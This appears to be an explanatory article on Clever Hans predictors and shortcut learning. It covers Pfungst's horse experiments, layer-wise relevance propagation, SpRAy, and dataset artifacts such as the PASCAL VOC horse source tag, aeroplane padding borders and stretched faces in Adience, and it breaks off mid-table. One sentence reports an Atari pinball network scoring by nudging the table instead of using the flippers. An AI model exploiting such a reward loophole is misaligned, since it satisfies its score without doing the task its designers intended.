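# Dataset artifacts and biases found by explaining model decisions: horse photographs, age prediction, Atari games and later cases

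## Unintended cues and how explanation methods expose them

A machine-learning model can score well on a test set while relying on an unintended cue. This is an input feature or game mechanism that its designers never meant it to use, such as a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph or a loophole in the rules of a game. Often the cue works because of a spurious correlation, a statistical link between cue and label that holds in the dataset but may not hold elsewhere. A model that gets its right answers from such a correlation is called a Clever Hans predictor. Its test score can match that of a model that learned the intended task, so researchers use explanation methods, which are procedures that report which parts of an input, or which internal features, a model's output depended on.

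### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Mr. von Osten, believed Hans could read, count and calculate, and Hans did usually tap out the right answer with his hoof. *Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reported the experiments that explained how the horse did this.

Pfungst gave Hans each kind of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 tests when no person could see the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that nobody knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers.

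The experiments had shown that Hans depended on the people around him, but had not yet identified the cue. Von Osten thought that the horse could hear a questioner's inner speech. In his tests, 95% of the answers in 20 tests were wrong with the sound supposedly blocked, and all 28 answers were right with the path to the ear open. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the sound blocked, even when he did not put the question to himself at all. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. When he fitted the horse with large blinders, Hans gave 2 correct answers in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he could.

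The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Hans had already failed at arithmetic when the cue was removed, and Pfungst confirmed its role by making the movements on purpose. Lowering his head started the tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not he had asked anything. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. The equivalent in machine learning is an intervention test, in which an experimenter adds, removes or alters a suspected cue and measures how the model's output changes.

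Psychologists named this kind of error after the horse, and machine-learning researchers borrowed the name. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied it to an image classifier that recognised many horse photographs by a source tag. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, mention the Clever Hans effect alongside "dataset bias" and other names for such errors, but prefer "shortcut learning". They note that comparative psychologists speak of "unintended cue learning", and give the example of rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by subtle differences in colour but were smelling the paint. The rats lost this ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

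### Why a held-out test set misses a shared cue

Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. This reveals when a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not when it relies on an unintended cue present in both parts.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions. It had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the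 moons were smaller than the stars.

Suppose the training and test images both come from a distribution $P$. If the location rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every image that $P$ can produce, they get the same score on every sample from $P$, however large. Only images from outside $P$ can distinguish them. In practice, a tag or background typically accompanies only some of the images in a class. A model can then use the cue where it occurs and other features elsewhere, and any resulting gain in training accuracy carries over to the test images.

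Collecting more data in the same way does not fix this, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. The model's design matters somewhat. Their network could take the location shortcut because it was fully connected, with separate weights for each position in the image. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

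Lapuschkin and colleagues consider it valid in theory to search for cues by varying every property of the input and watching the output, but close to impossible in practice because there are far too many possible variations. Explanation methods help mainly by giving the experimenter an idea of what to vary.

### Artifacts, context and loopholes

Some unintended cues are dataset artifacts, which enter the data through collection, labelling or preprocessing. Examples include a photographer's tag and the borders that software adds to make an image square, although Lapuschkin and colleagues class the borders separately as a "training artifact". An artifact has no real connection with the object and can in principle be removed from the data.

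Context is harder to deal with because the connection is real, as it is between boats and water. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. Their average precision on boats was fairly close, at 70.88% for the Fisher vector model and 77.20% for the network. The researchers then produced heatmaps, which show how much each pixel counted for or against a decision. The network's evidence lay mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector model's lay mostly on the water below it. The same pattern appeared when they averaged the heatmaps over all the landscape-format boat pictures. Removing this cue would require adding photographs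 of boats on land, because cleaning the existing data would not be enough.

In a game, the unintended cue can be a loophole in the task. The pinball-playing network, for example, scored points by nudging the virtual table and ignored the flippers. Because there may be no dataset to clean, the remedy is to change the game or the reward.

All of these classifications depend on what the designer wanted. Water is a good feature for "boat" if the task is to sort holiday photographs into scenes, but it can mislead a model that has to find boats in a dry dock. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on systematically different data. This definition helps, but someone still has to choose the different data, and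 that choice also depends on the purpose.

Human practice does not settle whether a model's cue is legitimate. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, though they cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. In medicine, a designer may want a model to notice things that doctors overlook, so a departure from human reasoning is not automatically a fault. In the pinball case, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the network was doing exactly what it was trained to do, within the rules of the game. Whether this counts as cheating depends on expectations about fair play that nobody had put into the reward. Deciding whether a surprising heatmap reveals an error therefore also requires someone to specify what the model is for.

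### Sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation

Suppose a network takes an image with pixels $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and outputs a score $f(x)$ for the label "horse". Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the size of the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_p$, which measures how strongly a small change to that pixel would change the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues stress that this describes how the function varies near the image but does not explain the score the network gave.

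Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attempt to do that. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way of dividing the output score among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, $R_p$. Positive relevance is evidence for the label and negative relevance is evidence against it. The shares should add up to the output:

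$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

This is the conservation rule. To compute the shares, LRP starts with the whole score at the output and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Consider a neuron $j$ whose relevance $R_j$ is already known. Each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed some amount $z_{ij}$ to it, usually the activation of $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. LRP splits $R_j$ in proportion to those contributions. A lower neuron normally feeds several neurons above it, so its relevance is the sum of what it gets back from each:

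$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}} R_j$$

The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

An example with a single unit shows how this differs from sensitivity analysis. The unit is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. One input measures animal shape and has value 1 and weight 2. The other measures a tag and has value 3 and weight 1. The output is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 5$. LRP assigns $\tfrac{2}{5} \times 5 = 2$ to the shape and $\tfrac{3}{5} \times 5 = 3$ to the tag. The gradient is the pair of weights, 2 for the shape and 1 for the tag.

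| Input | Value | Weight | LRP relevance | Gradient | Fall in output if the input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal shape | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tag | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

LRP ranks the tag first and the gradient ranks the shape first. Both rankings are correct, because the unit is more sensitive to a small change in shape but the tag contributed more to this output. Someone looking for unintended cues usually wants to know what contributed to the output, and in this example the LRP figures also match the effect of deleting an input.

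Relevance does not always match the effect of removing an input, even for a single neuron. Adding a constant of −4 to the weighted sum makes the output 1. Dividing this output in the same proportions gives 0.4 to the shape and 0.6 to the tag. But deleting either input makes the sum negative and the output 0, so the two matter equally on a deletion test.

The basic rule also has a numerical weakness. Suppose that a neuron has relevance 1 and receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, which nearly cancel. Their sum is 0.1, so the rule sends back relevances of 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues proposed two main variants to control this:

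- The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the size of the denominator. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the relevances in this example shrink to 50 and −49.5. They now add up to only 0.5, because the constant has absorbed the rest. Constant bias terms inside a network can absorb relevance in the same way, so conservation is often only approximate.
- The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the positive input gets a relevance of 1 and the negative input gets 0. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, they get 2 and −1. Some later papers, including *Analyzing Classifiers*, subtract the beta term and so write this second setting as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$.

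Other rules handle special situations. In the Atari games, for example, black background pixels have the value zero, so a rule that multiplies activations by weights would never assign them any relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a rule based on the weights alone in the lowest layer.

The choice of rule matters because conservation, the requirement that the inputs' relevance scores add up to the model's output, still allows unreasonable explanations. Bach and colleagues give an example that meets this requirement but assigns every input the same sign as the output, so nothing in the image could count against the decision. They describe LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, which means two LRP heatmaps of the same decision can differ.

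Since relevances are shares of a total, one can add them up over any region of an image. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues used this to measure reliance on context. They took the average relevance per pixel outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object and divided it by the average inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|} \sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|} \sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

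A high $\mu$ means that the classifier relies heavily on the surroundings. The measure is rough: the box around an aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off, for example, contains a good deal of sky, which all counts as "inside".

Four other explanation methods are in common use:

- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output falls.
- LIME makes many altered copies of an input, collects the model's outputs on them, and fits a simple model that approximates the original one near that input.
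- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and adds them up into a coarse heatmap.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two.

### From a surprising heatmap to an intervention test

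None of these methods proves that a model relies on a cue. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a paper about verbal explanations of language models, Šekrst and Geld (2026) treat an explanation as a hypothesis until someone changes what it refers to and checks the result. Their main example is an experiment in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that it reached "Austin" through a feature for Texas. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Heatmaps need the same kind of test, especially because experiments with planted cues have raised doubts about how faithful they are.

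The cases that began with heatmaps mostly follow the same procedure, which starts when a heatmap assigns relevance to a region that someone who knows the task would not expect to matter, such as an empty corner. The heatmap shows only a location in one image, and that location may contain several features. High relevance in a corner could be due to a tag, a patch of grass or a dark border.

The next step is to search the data for whatever occupies that place and check whether it correlates with the label. People rarely do this unprompted. The horse tags in PASCAL VOC 2007 had gone unnoticed even though the set contains only 9,963 images. A search can show that a spurious correlation exists in the data, but not whether a model has learned it. In the boat comparison, for example, the network relied far less on water than the Fisher vector model did, though both trained on much the same sort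 of photographs.

An intervention test then checks whether the cue affects the model's decisions. Removing the cue from an image shows whether the model's answer depended on it, and inserting it into an image of something else shows whether it can cause a wrong label. The two results can differ, because a model with enough other evidence may keep its answer when the cue is removed but still mislabel an unrelated image when the cue is added.

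Such tests can also mislead, as the experiments with the horse showed. Pfungst's first blinders were too small, and in many trials he could not tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Observers who counted those doubtful trials as "not seen" concluded that the horse did not need to see the questioner. Similarly, an image edit that leaves part of a tag visible could make it seem that a model does not rely on the tag when it does. The edit itself can also cause a failure, for example when a grey rectangle over the tag is unlike anything in the training data. Pfungst guarded against this kind of error by keeping the large blinders on whether or not the questioner was in view. Hans still answered correctly in 89% of trials when the questioner stepped into view, so the discomfort of wearing the blinders could not explain his failures.

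## Horse photographs with a source tag

The photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 come from a yearly computer-vision competition that began in 2005. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes how the competition gave researchers a shared set of labelled images and a shared way of scoring models. Software collected the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse images, in both the training and the test data, had such a source tag at the bottom, often in the left corner.

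Bach and colleagues found the tag while comparing the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network in *Analyzing Classifiers*. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied the case further in 2019. The two groups largely overlap, and Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person.

### How the two classifiers worked

The Fisher vector classifier computes a long list of statistics about small patches of an image and applies a linear rule to that list. It first shrinks the image to at most 480 pixels on the longer side, converts it to greyscale, and computes a local descriptor for each of tens of thousands of overlapping patches. A local descriptor is a list of 128 numbers that records the strength and direction of the edges in a patch. The classifier then compresses each descriptor to 80 numbers.

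It then compares every descriptor with a Gaussian mixture model, which the researchers fitted beforehand to descriptors from the training images. The mixture has 256 components, and each one represents a typical kind of patch. Component $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, which is roughly how common that kind of patch is, a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. For a descriptor $l$, the mixture gives the degree $\gamma_k(l)$ to which it belongs to component $k$, and the classifier computes three quantities:

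$$\Psi_{\pi_k}(l) = \frac{\gamma_k(l) - \pi_k}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}, \qquad \Psi_{\mu_k}(l) = \frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}} \cdot \frac{l - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \Psi_{\sigma_k}(l) = \frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{2\pi_k}} \left( \frac{(l - \mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2} - 1 \right)$$

The three quantities measure whether the image has more of this kind of patch than usual, how its patches differ from the typical one, and whether they vary more or less than usual. The Fisher vector is the average of these quantities over all the descriptors. If the mixture has one component with mean 5 and spread 2, and an image's descriptors are the numbers 6, 7 and 8, their deviations from the mean are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 spreads, so the second quantity averages 1.

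Averaging discards the positions of the patches. To keep some of that information, the classifier computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quadrants. With 80 numbers per descriptor and 256 components, each area yields $256 \times (1 + 2 \times 80) = 41{,}216$ numbers, or about 330,000 for the image. The classifier rescales these numbers, then a linear support vector machine multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Each of the 20 classes has its own machine, because a photograph can contain several kinds of object.

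The horse classifier has separate weights for the bottom-left quadrant, one of the eight areas, so it can learn to count the tag's letter-like edges towards "horse" there and ignore such edges everywhere else.

The other model was a convolutional network that came with the Caffe software package. It was pretrained, meaning it had already learned to sort ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, into 1,000 categories. The researchers replaced its 1,000 outputs with 20 and fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC. The network accepts only square inputs, so they shrank each image to 256 pixels on the longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the image's edge. They then cut five crops of 227 by 227 pixels from each square and added a mirrored copy of each, which made 115,300 training images.

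The Fisher vector classifier and the network differed in more than their design. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images, while the network was trained on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2012. The network's input images also had about half the resolution.

### Similar scores and different heatmaps

The researchers tested both models on the 2007 test images and scored each model by average precision, which is high when the model ranks images that contain an object above images that do not.

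| Class | Fisher vector | Network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 6.32 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 9.00 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 24.46 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.17 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | 12.13 |

Horses were among the Fisher vector model's four best classes, and its score on them was within about a point of the network's. There is no sign of a tag in these figures. The narrow gap is not suspicious in itself, since the two models also scored about the same on sofas, where both did poorly.

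In the published example, the network's heatmap showed relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap showed almost all of the relevance in the bottom-left corner, where the tag was. An average of many horse heatmaps showed the same concentration in that corner.

Bach and colleagues had also checked whether the Fisher vector heatmaps were meaningful. They took 5,774 correct detections across the 20 classes and replaced descriptors with random ones drawn from the mixture model, 100 at a time, starting with the most relevant. Scores fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order. The result supports the heatmaps in general but does not isolate the effect of the tag.

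### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

The researchers tested the tag's effect by both removing it and adding it. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse. The relevance in the corner where the tag had been disappeared, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the neural network's output.

For the reverse test, they placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly detected no horse, but it did detect one after they pasted the tag into the corner. The meadow was there both times, so the tag caused the change. The grass may still have brought the picture close to the threshold for "horse", and the tag might have had less effect on a car in a street.

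These tests cover only example images. Neither paper reports how far removing the tag from every photograph that has it would lower average precision on horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect over the whole class by comparing horse test images with and without the tag. The Fisher vector model detected a considerably larger share of the tagged images than of the untagged ones, while the network was largely unaffected.

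That comparison is weaker evidence than an intervention because it involves different photographs. The tagged ones came from the same horse-themed picture collection, so they may have been easier to recognise for other reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran into this problem with photographs that contained hurdles. The network did especially well on them, which suggested that it relied on the hurdles, but its heatmaps instead showed relevance on the jumping horses and the riders' knees.

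The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but it is limited because four-fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, and a model that could detect only tagged horses would miss all of those. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says the model recognised horses "by the presence of a copyright watermark". This is true of some of its decisions, but the model must have recognised the other horses in other ways.

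### Water, sky and the ratio of outside to inside relevance

The Fisher vector model also used context for many classes. It relied so heavily on water to identify boats that it assigned negative relevance to a sail or hull in front of the water or the horizon, which means that part of the boat counted as evidence against the label. A person blocking the view of the water also got negative relevance, even though almost a third of the boat photographs contain people. For aeroplanes, the model relied on empty sky in the upper quadrants, and trees or even parts of the aeroplane counted against the label when they interrupted it.

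The researchers also gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land. The network still assigned positive relevance to the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector model found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". This is a single image, but the boat heatmaps suggest that such images would cause trouble.

The researchers compared classes using the outside-to-inside ratio $\mu$, which in the 2019 version includes only pixels with positive relevance. Because $\mu$ compares averages per pixel, it can be below 1 even when most of the relevance lies outside the object's bounding box. For example, if 20,000 pixels inside the box share 60 units of relevance and 80,000 pixels outside share 120, the averages are 0.003 and 0.0015, so $\mu$ is 0.5, although two-thirds of the relevance lies outside.

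The Fisher vector model generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were especially high for boats and aeroplanes, and also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which tend to appear together in photographs of rooms. They were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues suggest this is because all three appear in similar streets, so the street does not help tell them apart.

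A model can have a low ratio without having learned the object's shape. The Fisher vector model had a low ratio for sheep, but it was mostly responding to the texture of wool, which lies inside the box. The network responded to the animal's outline and was far more accurate on sheep.

Lapuschkin and colleagues conjecture that models tend to perform better on classes for which they use less context. For the Fisher vector model, they drew one trend line through all 20 classes and another that left out boats and aeroplanes as outliers. I am wary of the second line because the model scores well on those two classes while using a lot of context, which makes them the clearest exceptions to the conjecture.

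### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

All of these findings required someone to look through heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a model's heatmaps for one class into groups so that a person can inspect a few examples from each. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
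2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this network of links.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates how many groups there are, and then assign the heatmaps to groups.

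The matrix in the third step is the normalised graph Laplacian. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they do not, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries count the links of each heatmap. Then

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2}(D - W)D^{-1/2}$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups that have no links between them.

A small example shows why. Take six heatmaps in two groups of three, where each heatmap has a link to the other two in its group and none to the other group. Every heatmap then has two links, and the part of $L_{\text{sym}}$ that belongs to one group is

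$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} & 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ gives zero because each row adds up to zero, so 0 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by $(1, -1, 0)$ gives $(1.5, -1.5, 0)$, so 1.5 is also an eigenvalue, and $(1, 0, -1)$ gives the same eigenvalue. Together, the two groups have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The jump after the second value shows that there are two groups.

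Real groups are rarely this separate, so SpRAy relies on gaps between eigenvalues instead of counting zeros. If one heatmap in the first group is also linked to one in the second, the eigenvalues become approximately 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. Only one is exactly zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue.

For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. They identified four strategies:

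- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in a portrait-format image
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- detecting a source tag in a landscape-format image

The tag probably forms two groups because it occupies a different part of the grid in tall and wide images. SpRAy compares only where relevance lies, not what is there, so it can split one cue into two groups and could merge two cues that occur in the same place. Someone still has to look at the images to decide what those in each group have in common.

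The researchers ran the same analysis on the horse photographs and on the network's heatmaps. In both cases, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first one, which indicates a single group. The tag covers so few pixels that it has little effect on how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmap of a model that relies on it.

SpRAy can also help researchers choose which classes to examine first. The researchers ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, where a low value suggests separate groups. For the Fisher vector model, horses came first and boats second. The researchers already knew about both problems, so the ranking mainly tested the method. Later researchers extended SpRAy to much larger datasets.

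### Padded borders in the aeroplane photographs

The analysis did reveal something new about how the network classified aeroplanes. Its aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps between their eigenvalues, and in one small group the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The researchers had filled these strips by repeating edge pixels to make the images square. In a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this padding is usually a smooth band of blue. The researchers had missed this pattern when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

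They tested this cue much more thoroughly than the horse tag. They prepared all the aeroplane test images in five other ways: mirroring the image at its edges, cropping it to a square, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. Each change lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than a random plain colour or cropping did.

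Some of this decline could have had other causes, since cropping also enlarges the object and the network had probably seen few images with noisy edges. The test on photographs without aeroplanes is more convincing, because sky-blue strips raised the average aeroplane score without adding anything that looks like an aeroplane. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape images, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait images, which need it at the sides. This matches the heatmaps, which showed most of the relevance at the top and bottom.

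These results are changes in the model's score, and the paper does not report how many images changed label. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network could produce many false alarms if someone pointed a camera at the sky, but they did not test this. They also note that the network recognised aeroplanes mostly by the aeroplanes themselves and used the border as additional evidence.

### Why the network ignored the tag

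Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons for the difference between the two models. The Fisher vector model treated areas of the image separately, which made it easy to learn cues that always appear in the same place, and its training set was small and lacked variety. The network had already learned from ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses. In their view, it therefore already had filters that responded to animals and were insensitive to the quirks of PASCAL VOC, so fine-tuning mainly matched existing features to new labels.

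This is plausible, but Bach and colleagues did not test it. They did not train the same network without pretraining, or a Fisher vector classifier without the separate areas. Other differences between the models, such as input resolution, could also have contributed. A letter 10 pixels high in the Fisher vector model's input would be about 5 pixels high in the network's. Bach and colleagues suggest that low resolution made the texture of wool harder for the network to detect, and the same could be true of small print. They also computed the network's heatmaps on the central crop, which cuts about 14 pixels from each edge of the square and may have removed part of the tag. The figure of one tagged horse image in five is for the 2007 data, but the network was fine-tuned on the 2012 edition.

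The padding result also limits what pretraining can explain. The researchers attribute the padding cue to fine-tuning, though they add that padding during pretraining may also have contributed. If fine-tuning was the source, the filters from ImageNet did not prevent the network from learning a new artifact.

Later work found signs that other deep networks also use the horse tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 network on PASCAL VOC 2007. They made many slightly different versions of the network by switching off random neurons, and computed an LRP heatmap for each. In their example, the tag had positive relevance in at least 95% of the versions. They did not test whether removing the tag changed the prediction, or say whether the network started from ImageNet weights.

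Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a convolutional network to treat ImageNet photographs as normal and PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies. The network produces a map of anomaly scores and sums them to score the whole image, so high values on the map contribute directly to the output. This is not guaranteed for a heatmap computed afterwards. In some horse images the highest values were on the tag, and in others they were on bars and fences. This evidence also consists of example images, but together with the VGG16 result it makes it unlikely that depth alone prevents networks from using the tag. A direct test of pretraining would compare the same network with and without it on the same data, as researchers did with photographs of faces.

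## Age and gender estimation from faces

The comparison on horse photographs could not show how much pretraining protects a network from unintended cues, because the two classifiers also differed in many other ways. Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) made a cleaner comparison in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*. They trained the same networks on the same photographs of faces, starting some from random weights and others from pretrained ones. They also prepared the photographs in two ways, one of which distorted faces, especially children's.

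### The Adience photographs and the four networks

The photographs come from Adience, a benchmark from 2014. It contains 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people, with the wide range of poses, lighting and image quality found in everyday pictures. Each photograph is labeled as male or female and as one of eight age groups: 0–2, 4–6, 8–13, 15–20, 25–32, 38–43, 48–53, and 60 or over. The benchmark is divided into five parts so that researchers can test on each part after training on the other four, then average the results.

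Researchers usually report two scores for age. Accuracy is the share of photographs that a model puts in the right age group. One-off accuracy also counts a neighbouring group as correct, such as the 8–13 group for a five-year-old. The first system tested on Adience, which did not use a neural network, scored 45.1% for accuracy and 79.5% for one-off accuracy. By 2016 the best network had reached 64.0% and 96.6%.

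Lapuschkin and colleagues compared four networks:

- AdienceNet is a small convolutional network that other researchers had built for this benchmark.
- CaffeNet has a similar design, with two more convolutional layers and much larger fully connected layers.
- GoogleNet is deeper and applies filters of several sizes in parallel.
- VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with very small filters, followed by three fully connected layers.

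The initial weights were either random or pretrained on ImageNet or IMDB-WIKI, a collection of 523,051 age-labelled photographs of celebrities from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The IMDB-WIKI weights came from a network that had first been pretrained on ImageNet.

The researchers could compare results with and without pretraining only for CaffeNet and GoogleNet. They always started AdienceNet from random weights because nobody had published pretrained ones, and they used VGG-16 only with pretrained weights because it took so long to train.

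### How alignment stretched children's faces

Before training, software usually aligns the faces so that they all appear in a similar position. Adience comes in two aligned versions. Rotation alignment turns each photograph until the face is roughly level. In-plane alignment also moves landmarks such as the eyes and mouth towards fixed positions in a reference frame. It does this with an affine transformation, which sends each point $(x, y)$ of the photograph to

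$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = A \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + b$$

Here $b$ shifts the whole image and $A$ is a 2-by-2 matrix. If $A$ is a rotation, all distances stay the same and the face keeps its proportions. An affine transformation also allows other matrices, including ones that stretch the image more in one direction than another.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reference frame puts the eyes 60 pixels apart and the mouth 66 pixels below them. A baby's eyes are also 60 pixels apart in the photograph, but the mouth is only 48 pixels below them. To match the frame, the alignment has to keep the width and multiply the height by $66/48 = 1.375$:

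$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.375 \end{pmatrix}$$

A head 160 pixels tall then becomes 220 pixels tall without getting any wider.

Lapuschkin and colleagues observed that the reference frame used for Adience suited adults, and that fitting children's faces to it gave their heads proportions unusual for their age. In-plane alignment tended to lengthen faces vertically, and in some photographs it failed completely. These are dataset artifacts caused by preprocessing, like the padded borders in the aeroplane photographs.

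The paper shows five children from the 0–2 group who received the right label under rotation alignment but an older one under in-plane alignment. GoogleNet placed one of them in the 8–13 group, two groups too high. The stretching is a plausible cause, since children's faces become longer as they grow. But five selected examples do not show how often this happened, and the paper gives no error rate for young children. It also does not state whether a single network classified both versions of each photograph. If each version went to a network trained on that kind of alignment, the two networks may have differed in other ways.

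The problem is barely visible in the overall scores. This table gives the accuracy of the age estimates, in per cent, when the training and test images had the same alignment. The last column is for networks trained on both versions together and tested on rotation-aligned images.

| Network | Initial weights | In-plane | Rotation | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdienceNet | Random | 51.4 | 51.9 | 53.6 |
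| CaffeNet | Random | 52.1 | 52.3 | 54.3 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 51.6 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| GoogleNet | Random | 54.3 | 53.3 | 56.2 |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | 56.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 53.6 | – | 56.5 |
| VGG-16 | IMDB-WIKI | 59.7 | – | 62.8 |

Rotation alignment usually did slightly better, but the difference was never more than 1.2 points. The randomly initialised GoogleNet did a point better with in-plane alignment. The paper gives only averages over the five parts of the data, so some of these differences could be due to chance. One would expect small differences when the training and test images are stretched in the same way.

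### Testing each network on the other alignment

To see how much the networks depended on the alignment, Lapuschkin and colleagues swapped the test sets. They gave the networks trained on in-plane images the rotation-aligned test images, and the other way round. This is an intervention test on the whole test set, because the people and their ages stay the same and only the preprocessing changes. These are the results for age:

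| Network | Initial weights | Training alignment | Same alignment | Other alignment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdienceNet | Random | In-plane | 51.4 | 40.8 | 10.6 |
| AdienceNet | Random | Rotation | 51.9 | 46.9 | 5.0 |
| CaffeNet | Random | In-plane | 52.1 | 40.3 | 11.8 |
| CaffeNet | Random | Rotation | 52.3 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
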